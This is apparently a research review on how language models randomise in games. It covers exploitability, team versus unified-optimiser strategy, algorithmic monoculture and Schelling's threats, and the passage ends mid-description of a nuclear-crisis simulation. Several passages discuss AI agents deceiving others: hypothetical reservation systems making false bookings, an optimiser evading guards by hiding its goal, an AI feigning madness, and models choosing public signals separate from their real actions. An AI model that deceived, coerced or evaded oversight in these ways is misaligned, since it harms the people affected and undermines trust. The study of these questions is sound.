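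Asking a model for several choices in a single answer improves the overall frequencies, but each choice still depends on the ones before it. When Yang and Zhang asked for two choices at once with a probability of 49 per cent for "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". When they asked for ten choices at 15 per cent, most models gave exactly one "1" in nearly every set, although independent random choices would often include none, two or three.

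Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older models of different sizes play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves and against each other. The prompt included the equilibrium strategy, a fifty-fifty mix. When they answered without reasoning, the three larger models showed each side about half the time, but they did it by alternating between the two. In some games with the temperature at zero, neither player ever changed its pattern, and one won every round even though both players' totals matched the equilibrium exactly.

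Only the smallest of the four, Llama-3-8B, drifted towards one side when answering directly. Foster's summary of this work, that models lock into almost pure actions in matching pennies, describes Llama-3-8B much better than the other three.

### What training does to randomness

Companies build most chatbots by training a "base" model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. Researchers call this second stage alignment or instruction tuning. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, report that it makes models worse at acting unpredictably. Base models did better at producing random numbers and playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. The aligned models had favourite numbers, such as 7, and in some game situations a rival could predict them almost completely. Models with higher scores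 on common tests also tended to do worse on these tasks.

Jang and colleagues measured the effect in three families of small models by the share of probability that a model puts on the wrong answers, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. Instruction tuning raised the average over five tasks from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen. The error also grew in OLMo-2, another model, at each of the three training stages after the base model, all of which its developers published. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect.

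One likely reason is that this training usually rewards each answer separately. If one answer is slightly better than another, the model gets the most reward by giving it every time rather than varying its answers across conversations. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding whole groups of answers instead, but they didn't test this. Base models aren't a ready solution either, since all three that they tested failed on two of the five tasks.

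Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for a cause inside the models, but in a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in that game earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The three larger models they tested always cooperated when they answered directly. Inside the models, the choice leaned towards defecting for much of the computation, then swung towards cooperating near the end. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" triggered the swing, since the models no longer always cooperated when the actions were called "Circle" and "Square" instead. Base models already showed this swing, so instruction tuning isn't the source of every bias in strategic play.

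Changing one component of Llama-3-8B's internal activity could make the model more or less likely to cooperate. The same change gave no reliable control over its play in matching pennies, so this mechanism doesn't explain why models fail to randomise. In twelve other games with neutral names and random payoffs, where the only equilibrium is mixed, none of the four models played close to that equilibrium.

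### Random numbers from a tool or a string

The simplest remedy is to give the model a real random number generator. Foster offered each model a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 and let it decide whether and how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time. They typically chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. The average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size.

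In the game, by contrast, nobody told the models what odds to use. The table shows how much the tool changed their play. The last column is an opponent's average gain as a percentage of what it would earn in equilibrium.

| Model | Decisions in which it used the tool (*k* = 4 and 8) | Top as Row at *k* = 8, without → with tool (equilibrium 50%) | Left as Column at *k* = 8, without → with tool (equilibrium 12.5%) | Opponent's gain, without → with tool |
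|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95% → 55% | 17% → 11% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 98% → 58% | 23% → 16% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 99% → 74% | 2% → 9% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 99% → 78% | 0% → 0.3% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 99.7% → 99% | 15% → 9% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 97% → 53% | 47% → 31% | 56.2% → 13.7% |

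Gemma and Nemotron remained the easiest to exploit, for opposite reasons. Gemma used the random number generator in 98 per cent of decisions at *k* = 2, where its reasoning favoured neither action, but hardly ever when the prizes were unequal. Nemotron used it nearly every time but often with the wrong odds, which the generator can't correct, and as Column it still played Left far too often. Foster recommends that designers who know the right odds state them and supply the generator.

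A random number tool also relies on secrecy. Foster's software computed its numbers from a master seed that the models never saw, and he published the seeds so that others could check the results. In a real contest, a rival that had the seed and the tool's program would only need to know how the model turns numbers into actions to predict what it will do, and the rival could often learn this from a copy of the model.

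Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, propose a remedy that needs no tool. The prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its choice from that string. For example, Bob could write ten characters, add up their numerical codes and show heads if the total is even. His characters don't have to be very random. If each code is independently even 70 per cent of the time, the probability that the total is even is

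$$\frac{1 + 0.4^{10}}{2} \approx 0.50005$$

Combining many biased characters in this way removes nearly all the bias. Real models generate each character partly based on the previous ones, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for a more complicated calculation, as long as each character remains partly unpredictable.

The prompt was tested on five models. With it, DeepSeek-R1 simulated a coin that should land heads 30 per cent of the time about as well as an ordinary random number generator. GPT-4o's error fell by 92 per cent but was still about five times as large as the generator's. The prompt works less well in small models, which may get the arithmetic wrong, and it can fail if a model uses only the first character of its string.

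These results seem to clash with those of Jang and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o. When they had it follow a sampling procedure step by step, its average error fell only from 0.52 to 0.48. They attribute this to the random number that the model makes up for the procedure. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of tries, and when told not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. If the procedure usually starts from 42, it usually gives the same result, even when the model calculates correctly. A long string probably works better because it combines many small choices, so one favourite character matters less.

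Misaki and Akiba also tested their string prompt against opponents that learn. A model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten programs that look for patterns and that, unlike the model, could see the full record of play. With the string prompt, the model's average score was close to zero, as expected of a good random player. It did worse with only an instruction to choose randomly, and lost consistently when it could choose by any method.

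The string gives less protection against a rival that knows more than the record. A rival that can read the model's reasoning before the move can do the same calculation, and one with the model's weights, prompt and sampling seed could reproduce the string. Misaki and Akiba found that long reasoning can produce complicated strings even at a temperature of zero, but anyone running the same model with the same prompt and settings should then get the same string.

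### What a rival can gain, and from how many copies

To calculate an opponent's gain, Foster divided each model's replies to each prompt into two halves. He used one half to find the opponent's best action and the other to measure how much that action would earn. For the commercial models, each half contained only five replies. Even so, when these models had no tool, an opponent could earn 16 to 26 per cent more than in equilibrium.

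Some mistakes let the opponent gain more than others. If Row always plays Top, Column can play Right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5, a gain of one third. At *k* = 8, a Column who always plays Right lets Row earn 2 instead of 1.875, only 7 per cent more. But if Row knows that Column will play Left, Row can earn 8. Nemotron allowed this by choosing the first action on the list, which helps explain why it was by far the easiest to exploit without the tool.

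With the tool, the opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 per cent against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. For Haiku and Luna, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the samples were small, so an opponent who knew the models' exact odds might still gain up to 14 per cent against Haiku and 19 per cent against Luna, by Foster's estimates.

No opponent tried to exploit the models in this experiment. Each game was a single round, and Foster calculated the possible gains afterwards. A model that loses several rounds in a row might respond by using its random number tool, or by alternating between actions, which would make it even easier to predict. The three commercial models also come from the cheaper end of their companies' ranges, so flagship models may behave differently. Yang and Zhang did test two of the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a variant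 of matching pennies, both models calculated the right mix of actions but then nearly always played the more likely one.

What a rival learns from one copy of a model may also help it against other copies. Foster compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, treating each pair as two copies of the model playing for different customers. Two fair coins would agree half the time. Without the tool, two copies of the same model playing Row agreed at least 90 per cent of the time in every case except Gemini at *k* = 4, where the figure was 57 per cent. With the tool, agreement fell to about half for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but two copies of Gemma still agreed 98 per cent of the time at *k* = 8.

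A rival could therefore rent a copy of a model, study it, and use what it learns against someone else's copy. This assumes that both copies receive the same prompt and settings. The rival may not know the other owner's prompt, and a different prompt could make its predictions wrong, since changing the order of two letters reversed some models' choices. Foster leaves open whether the same habits persist across different prompts and tasks.

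## Many independent agents against one unified optimiser

A simple argument suggests that a group of separate agents can never do better against a rival than a unified optimiser that controls every body or copy itself. Separate agents with different designs might seem harder to outguess, because copies of the same language model tend to make the same choices. A rival who has studied one copy can often predict the others.

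### What separate agents cannot do

Suppose Bob and Carol are on the same side against Alice. They agree on their odds in advance, but each then makes a separate random draw. If Bob takes action *x* with probability *b*(*x*) and Carol takes action *y* with probability *c*(*y*), the probability that both happen is

$$P(x,y) \;=\; b(x)\,c(y)$$

A unified optimiser that controls both bodies can match Bob and Carol's probabilities by making two separate draws. It can also make one draw and have both bodies act on it, which produces combinations of probabilities that Bob and Carol can't. So if it has the same information as they do and hides its draws equally well, it can guarantee an average payoff at least as high as the best they can guarantee.

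A variant of matching pennies shows how large the difference can be. Bob and Carol each show heads or tails while Alice guesses a side, and they win if they show the same side and Alice guesses the other. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) works through an equivalent game. A unified optimiser controlling both Bob and Carol can toss one hidden coin and have them both show the result. Alice then guesses wrong half the time, so the optimiser wins half the rounds.

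If Bob and Carol toss separate coins, let *b* and *c* be their probabilities of showing heads. They win with probability *bc* if Alice guesses tails and (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) if she guesses heads. She knows their odds, so she makes the guess that is worse for them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

$$bc\,(1-b)(1-c) \;=\; b(1-b)\cdot c(1-c) \;\le\; \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 \;=\; \tfrac1{16}$$

The smaller of the two is therefore at most 1/4, which Bob and Carol reach by tossing fair coins. With *n* teammates who must all match, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Ten separate teammates therefore win one round in 1,024, while an optimiser with ten bodies still wins half the rounds.

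Bob's coin toss hides his choice from Carol as well as from Alice. Bob and Carol's choices give Alice two bits of surprise a round, compared with one bit from the optimiser, but the pair win half as often as the optimiser does.

Separate teammates also do worse when Alice knows their odds. If she had to reveal her odds first, Bob and Carol could both show the side she guesses less often and win at least half the time. Between two single players, the order wouldn't matter, by von Neumann's theorem, but Farina shows that the theorem fails for a team whose members draw separately.

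The standard theory of such teams comes from *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). In a team-maxmin equilibrium, teammates with the same payoffs choose separate mixed strategies that guarantee them the highest possible average payoff against an adversary who knows those strategies. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), no other equilibrium is better for the team.

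Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose Bob, Carol and Alice all choose heads every time. Bob and Carol never win, but neither can do better by switching alone, because their coins would no longer match. Agents that each learn by adjusting only their own play could get stuck in this equilibrium.

In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) calculate the most a team can lose by drawing separately. They divide what the team could guarantee with shared draws by what it can guarantee with separate ones, and call this ratio the price of uncorrelation. For *k* teammates with *m* actions each, it is never more than *m*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. The coin game reaches this limit, since ½ divided by 2<sup>−*k*</sup> is 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>. In other games the ratio is 1, so the team loses nothing. For example, if Bob and Carol each play their own match of ordinary matching pennies against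 Alice, two separate fair coins do as well as any joint plan.

### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

Bob and Carol can use a shared draw without becoming a single agent. Farina describes teammates who meet in secret before a game, write several joint plans, put each in an envelope and pick one at random. They then follow that plan without communicating. If they can't meet, they can use a common clock to seed the same random number generator. But Alice can also read the clock, so Bob and Carol need to keep some other part of the method secret.

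In the coin game, this makes them as good as the optimiser. In longer games they may still do worse, because they can't tell each other what they learn during play. Farina notes that if they can communicate privately throughout, the team effectively becomes a single player.

Teammates may also share only some of their randomness. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, study a three-person version of the coin game in which each source of randomness is a "die" that gives a number between 0 and 1. The team's best guaranteed chance of winning depends on who can see which die:

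| What the three teammates share | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| One die, seen by two of them | 25% |
| Three dice, each seen by a different pair | 27.8% |
| One die, seen by all three | 50% |

With three dice, each player sees two of them and shows heads if both numbers are at least *α*. All three then show heads if every die is at least *α*, and all three show tails if at least two dice are below it. These have equal probability when

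$$(1-\alpha)^3 \;=\; 3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$$

This gives *α* ≈ 0.347 and a probability of about 0.278 for each side. Brice and colleagues prove that no other plan does better. They also show that a die Alice can see is useless to the team.

If a team can try again after a failure, it may lose very little when its members randomise separately. In an example from *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), a team of two robots tries to get one robot through a guarded door. The guard scans one robot each round. A robot gets through if it crosses while the guard is scanning the other, and it can try again if the guard catches it. But if both robots cross at once, they break and the team loses.

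With a shared coin, the robots can choose which of them crosses. They get through half the time in each round, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. Without one, each can cross with a small probability *ε*. In any round they succeed with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*) and break with probability *ε*², so their overall chance of success is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^2} \;=\; 1-\varepsilon$$

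At *ε* = 0.01, the separate agents succeed 99 per cent of the time, but take an average of 100 rounds instead of two. They can therefore almost match the optimiser here if they have plenty of time.

### Local information and separate secrets

The argument for the optimiser assumes that the optimiser knows everything the separate agents know. This may be false if Carol can see where Alice's guards are standing but can't report it. Even then, the optimiser can give each body a rule for what to do in each situation, including the rule Carol would have followed. Separate agents have an advantage only if they know something that the optimiser can't collect in time or cover with a rule.

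Private motives can make an agent look random even if it doesn't randomise. The optimiser has only one goal, so it may lack this source of variety, but it can easily use a random number generator instead. Information about Alice's guards is harder to replace.

Different motives can also weaken a group. Each robot at the door might prefer the other to take the risk. Zhang (2025), in *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players*, points out that earlier theories of team games assume all teammates value outcomes the same way, although countries facing a common threat often don't.

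Keeping secrets separate can limit the damage from a theft. Suppose 100 bodies each play matching pennies against Alice, and she steals one seed. She wins 100 pennies a round if all the bodies use that seed, but only one if each has its own. A unified optimiser can also limit the damage this way, by letting each body toss its own coins and keeping no central record of the results.

In the game where Bob and Carol have to match, separate seeds don't help. If Alice can foresee Bob's choice, she guesses the same side and the pair can't win whatever Carol does. The optimiser can therefore use separate secrets for separate contests and a shared one where its bodies have to coordinate. Its weakness is that a thief who gets into the place where it plans may learn all its plans at once, whereas no member of an independent group knows the others' plans.

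### The cost of modelling different designs

A rival may have to study each new design before it can predict agents built to that design. Let *F* be the cost of studying one design from scratch, *c* the cost of applying the result to each agent, and *s* the share of the first study that carries over to every other design. The cost of modelling *N* agents is then

$$C \;=\; F\,[\,1+(N-1)(1-s)\,] \;+\; Nc$$

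For identical copies, *s* is 1 and the cost is *F* + *Nc*. For completely unrelated designs, *s* is 0 and the cost is *N*(*F* + *c*). If a study takes 1,000 hours and applying it takes one hour per agent, 100 agents would cost:

| The 100 agents | Total cost (hours) | Cost per agent (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1,100 | 11 |
| Related designs (*s* = 0.9) | 11,000 | 110 |
| Unrelated designs | 100,100 | 1,001 |

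Alice will study only the copies if beating an agent is worth 50 hours of work to her, and all three groups if it is worth 2,000. A single agent with no copies would also take her 1,001 hours to beat. Being different from one another therefore makes the agents no safer than an agent on its own, but it avoids the danger of being one of many copies.

A rival that studies one agent will find it hard to know in advance how much of what it learns will work against others. The adversary that beat KataGo did badly against two other Go programs, but its ring attack later worked against a program with a different type of network. Language models from several companies also made the same mistake in Foster's game with unequal prizes. Agents with different owners can therefore share the habits that a rival wants to exploit.

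Building 100 different designs may also cost the defender far more than building one and copying it, so if the budget is fixed, each design may be weaker. A unified optimiser can create variety too, by giving its bodies different programs. These programs may still have more in common than those of separate developers, because the same planner chose them all and may have missed the same problem in each.

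### One discovery that defeats every copy

Variety changes how failures are distributed, even when it doesn't reduce their average number. Suppose Alice has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fatal flaw in any given design, and that her chances are independent for unrelated designs. Whether she faces five copies of one agent or five different agents, she defeats half an agent on average. The extremes are very different:

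| | Five copies | Five unrelated designs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice defeats at least one | 10% | 41% |
| Alice defeats all five | 10% | 0.001% |

Variety makes the group much safer if it needs only one survivor to finish its task, but copies are safer if the agents guard five doors to the same vault, because Alice needs only one open door to get in.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) trace the same concern to farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Computer security researchers have long applied this comparison to networks of identical machines. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that relying on one algorithm can do harm even without an attack.

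In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. With a separate ranking, it might have hired someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has filled one of two posts. The committee can take the next name on its list, or meet again the next day and make a new list. Under fairly natural conditions, choosing from the new list is better on average.

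Their theorem says that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both used human evaluators. The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does equally well with either method.
2. If both firms use the algorithm, their total result is then the same as if the first to choose had used a human evaluator and the second had used one after a competitor with the algorithm.
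3. If both use human evaluators, the first to choose does just as well as in step 2. The second does better, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.
4. The total is therefore higher with two human evaluators. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a strict reason to use it without reversing this.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss has a limit. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the earlier paper.) With any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total is at most twice the total in any equilibrium. This result assumes, roughly, that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate this condition by any amount, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

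These results support using several independent judgements, but they don't show that independent decision-makers will use them. The two firms end up with the same algorithm because each decides for itself. A unified optimiser hiring for both could compare the totals and commission two separate rankings.

### Can a modeller keep up with agents that adapt?

A population may be hard to predict because its members respond to whoever is predicting them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods for building AI ignore this problem. The paper calls a system "solipsistic" if its designers treat the world as a fixed source of data and other agents as objects to predict. In its hypothetical example, three AI reservation services in San Francisco make false bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants'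 systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its own job well, but tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't eat out.

Trivedi and colleagues call exploitation "self-undermining" when it improves a system's score on past data but lowers its payoff in use. Let *θ* measure how hard the system exploits a pattern, *J* its real payoff, and *π<sub>j</sub>* the behaviour of another agent *j*. Then

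$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} \;+\; \sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}$$

The first term is what the system gains if nobody reacts. The second is the effect of the others' reactions, which is negative if they adapt in ways that hurt the system. If Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Alice earns more by showing heads more often, but doing so also gives Bob more reason to switch to tails. Exploitation backfires if the reactions are strong enough, but the result doesn't establish how strong they are in a particular contest.

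An obvious reply is that Alice can include the second term in her calculations, as the patrol program at Los Angeles airport accounts for attackers' responses. Trivedi and colleagues answer that prediction has three limits when many agents adapt. The reply works better against some of these limits than others.

No past data can show how people, companies and other AI systems will react to a powerful system that nobody has yet released, which is a strong objection to predicting from records. The objection is weaker if the other agents are programs that Alice can copy, because she can then release her system into a simulated population and watch how it reacts. Trivedi and colleagues themselves recommend testing AI systems among agents that adapt to them, but warn that a simulated population may not react as a real one would. Alice can't copy a government or a crowd, so her predictions about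 them will remain less reliable.

**Reflexivity.** Agents who know about a forecast may change their behaviour in response. The paper cites financial markets, where decades of better models haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders act on any pattern they find, which removes it. But a forecast can allow for its own effects. If Alice announces that Bob will show heads half the time, Bob has no reason to change how he plays, and Alice has no way to profit from the forecast. Reflexivity therefore limits a modeller's gains more than its accuracy, and only after the other agents have had time to react.

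A hundred agents with two actions each can act in 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) different combinations. If they choose independently, Alice needs only 100 probabilities to describe them all, far fewer than she would need to describe every joint plan open to a unified optimiser. Her problem is harder when each agent's next move depends on what the others did, as in the restaurant example, because she can no longer model them one at a time.

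Alice may not need to know what each agent will do. If 10,000 independent agents each toss a coin to choose between a northern and a southern road, she can't predict any one of them. But 95 per cent of the time, between 4,900 and 5,100 will take the northern road, so she can divide her guards between the roads in almost exactly the right proportion. A unified optimiser could send all 10,000 down the same road on the toss of one hidden coin. That plan uses one bit of randomness instead of 10,000, but Alice can't tell where to send her guards.

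Trivedi and colleagues add that a modeller trying to predict all these reactions must model the others' models of it, and so on endlessly, and that cutting this loop short means treating the others as fixed again. As with two players, agents can avoid the loop in theory if they forecast only the probabilities of each other's actions, though the known general solution needs an imaginary device. The paper also cites the failures of language models in repeated games, but these failures show the limits of those models and don't establish what a much better predictor could do.

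The paper's second main argument is that open societies wouldn't accept the surveillance and control that such prediction requires, even if the prediction worked. That may be a good reason not to build such a system, but it doesn't make a population harder for a ruthless rival to predict.

These arguments show that treating a population as fixed is dangerous, but not that the population has an advantage over the optimiser, because its members also have to predict one another and the optimiser can adapt too. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update an AI system in days, while organisations often take months to change. They do make a good case that a single optimiser is a single point of failure, since nothing else can correct it if its aims are slightly wrong. The opposing view, which they also discuss, is that a group of agents can fail in more places and can collude, deadlock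 or race one another to a bad result.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A rival that knows a unified optimiser's single goal may still be unable to predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with chess. If Alice could predict every move of a much stronger player, she could play just as well by making those moves herself. Since she is weaker, she can't predict every move, but she can be fairly sure the stronger player will win.

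In the game where the bodies have to match, Alice can work out even more from the optimiser's goal. She knows that both bodies will show the same side, that heads and tails are equally likely, and that the optimiser will win half the time, but none of this improves her guess. Basilico and colleagues note that when a game has a single equilibrium, a security team can forecast an attacker's behaviour perfectly, but if the attacker randomises, that forecast gives only the odds of each action.

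Knowing the optimiser's goal helps Alice more when every way of reaching it passes through the same place. Suppose the optimiser has to cross a bridge that it can reach by ten roads. If it chooses a road at random, a guard on one of them will meet it one time in ten, but a guard at the bridge will meet it every time. Ten agents with ten different destinations may have no bridge in common, so Alice would have to guard several places. Having many goals is therefore an advantage, although the optimiser can reduce it by hiding its goal or finding another way across the river.

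The result of a contest among many agents can also be harder to foresee, because it may not be what any of them wanted. Someone who knew the goals of all the reservation systems in San Francisco would probably have predicted full restaurants. This unpredictability helps the agents little, since they didn't choose the result and can't rely on it.

Even with a single strong player, predicting the winner depends on whether that player is strong in the situations its opponent can create. KataGo was far better at ordinary Go than the adversary that beat it, so a prediction based only on ordinary play would have been wrong. When the prediction is sound, Alice can still use it without knowing any of the moves. She can refuse to play or offer terms before the contest starts.

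## Threats and trust between rivals with some common interests

Offering terms before a contest makes sense only if both sides can gain from a deal or both would suffer without one. Neither is true in matching pennies, where Bob loses whatever Alice gains. But two armed countries would both suffer in a war, and a lender and a borrower can both profit from a loan. Rivals like these may do better by being predictable.

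In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) argues that rivals with some common interests often care more about being predicted correctly than about being unpredictable. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, a player randomises to stop the opponent from guessing its choice. Rivals with common interests may still hide some details. For example, a country in a limited war may want its enemy to know what limits it will observe, while randomising its air missions within those limits.

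### A threat that leaves something to chance

Suppose Bob is about to seize an island that Alice holds. The island is worth 5 to either of them, and a war would leave each 95 worse off than going without it. Alice could threaten war if he lands, but he has good reason not to believe her. Once he had taken the island, she would lose far more from a war than the island is worth.

Alice can threaten a risk of war more credibly than war itself. If she sends warships to the island, a collision, a false alarm or a panicking officer might start a war that neither side wants. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. The threat can work even if Alice doesn't prefer war, because the final decision is partly out of her control.

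Let *G* be what Bob gains by defying the threat, *L* what he loses in the disaster, and *q* the probability that defiance leads to disaster. If the disaster also wipes out his gain, he does better to give way when

$$(1-q)\,G - qL < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad q > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

For the island, the threshold is 5/100, or 5 per cent. At a risk of 6 per cent, Bob expects 0.94 × 5 − 0.06 × 95 = −1 from landing, so he stays away. If he would keep the island even after a war, the threshold is *G*/*L*, which is 5/95 or about 5.3 per cent. The two formulas give nearly the same answer whenever *L* is much larger than *G*.

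Schelling's ideal device for such a threat is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it stops on the wrong number. The threatener tells the rival the exact odds, and shows that the box will keep running until the rival complies and that nobody can turn it off.

Bob has to know the risk for the threat to work. If the true risk is 6 per cent but he believes it is 2 per cent, the threat fails to deter him from landing, and both sides still face a 6 per cent chance of war. So Alice's policy has to be entirely predictable, and only the outcome is uncertain. In matching pennies a player can publish the right odds without losing anything, but here Alice must publish them to deter Bob.

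The result of each spin still has to be unpredictable. If Bob could foresee it, he would land on a day when the wheel would stop on a safe number, which at these odds is 94 days in 100. The result also has to be out of Alice's control. If Bob thinks she can stop the wheel, he may hold out, hoping she will lose her nerve first. Schelling notes that a more automatic device gives the enemy less reason to test the threatener this way.

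A threat of this kind can remain credible after someone defies it. If Bob lands and no war follows, he has learned little about whether he overestimated the risk, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe.

### Why a smaller threat can be better

A promise burdens the person who made it when it succeeds, because they then have to keep it, while a threat does so when it fails. Alice can't be certain that Bob will give way to a threat, because he may misunderstand her, value the island much more than she thinks, or have lost control of his own troops. If she were certain, she could threaten as large a disaster as she liked.

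Suppose there is a probability *P* that Bob lands whatever she threatens. She keeps the island if the threat succeeds, and faces the risk *q* of war if it fails, so she expects

$$5\,(1-P) \;-\; 95\,P\,q$$

If *P* is 10 per cent, a threat of certain war is worth 4.5 − 9.5 = −5 to her, which is worse than giving up the island without a fight. A threat with a 6 per cent risk of war is worth about 3.9. A threat with any risk between 5 and 47 per cent is better than no threat, and the best risk is the smallest one that still deters Bob. If *P* is above about 51 per cent, no threat is worth making.

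This calculation assumes that the threat is equally likely to fail whatever its size. Schelling points out that this assumption fits cases where communication might break down better than cases where the rival's aims are unknown. Some burglars would give up at a small risk of prison and others only at a large one, so a bigger threat would deter more of them.

Some threats also endanger both sides as soon as someone makes them, which is another reason to keep them small. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, and the driver speeds up until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the driver's threat until the car is going dangerously fast, and both are in danger until he complies. If Alice's wheel carries a 1 per cent risk each day and Bob needs a week to withdraw, they face a 7 per cent chance of war even if he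 decides to comply at once. At 20 per cent a day, the chance is 79 per cent, and Alice would be foolish to start the wheel.

### The madman theory

Alice might instead try to convince Bob that she is mad enough to start a war deliberately. According to *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019), the strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave the first full account of this idea in a 1959 lecture. Richard Nixon later called it the "Madman Theory". He reportedly told an aide that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to stop the war.

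Ellsberg described two kinds of seemingly mad leader whose threats could be believable. One is unpredictable and seems to have at least a small chance of doing anything. The other is consistent and rational but has unusual priorities, such as not caring how much harm a war would do. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

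Unpredictability is a less useful way to threaten than Schelling's wheel because it may not stop when the rival complies. Let *r* be the probability that Alice starts a war even if Bob leaves the island alone. He then does better to comply only if

$$q \;>\; \frac{G + rL}{G+L}$$

If *r* is 4 per cent, Alice needs a risk of more than 8.8 per cent, rather than 5 per cent, to deter him. If she is just as likely to start a war whatever he does, she can't deter him, because giving up the island wouldn't make him safer.

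McManus divides apparent madness further, according to whether it affects everything a leader does or only certain issues. She thinks leaders do best when their rivals believe they have extreme aims only on the issue being negotiated. Her example is Adolf Hitler during the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when other governments at first thought he was extreme only about uniting Germans in one country. A leader who seems extreme on only one issue is fairly predictable. McManus claims only that her historical cases make the argument plausible, because other factors also affected how each crisis ended.

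The historical evidence gives the madman theory little support. McManus cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. She says in *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, an interview by the journalist Chakraborty, that Nixon wasn't consistent enough in acting mad, and that the Soviets considered him their favourite American president to work with. She also thinks Vladimir Putin's reputation for madness faded somewhat because he never used nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

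*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) is the first statistical test on a large number of cases. It uses news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. Such a reputation made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general, while during a crisis it could hurt or help, depending on the conditions. The analysis suggests that the harm comes from a commitment problem. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of a talk at a business school in China, describes the same problem, in which apparent madness makes threats more believable but makes it harder to promise peace, so rivals have less reason to concede. This is the effect of *r* in the formula above.

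Other evidence is more favorable to the madman theory. In some game-theoretic models, a rational leader can sometimes get a better deal by pretending to be crazy, although McManus notes that these models rely on narrow definitions of madness. Psychologists have found that displays of anger and changeable emotions can win concessions in negotiations. *Madman or Mad Genius?* reports five survey experiments in which apparent madness gave a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries, but also significant disadvantages at home that could cancel them out.

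An AI agent that pretended to be mad might fool a person, but it would find it especially hard to fool a rival that could read its program, since the rival would see that its calculations were normal. Schelling's wheel would still work as a threat, because the rival could confirm the odds by reading the program.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. In every turn, each model did three things:

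1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and, separately, what it would actually do.

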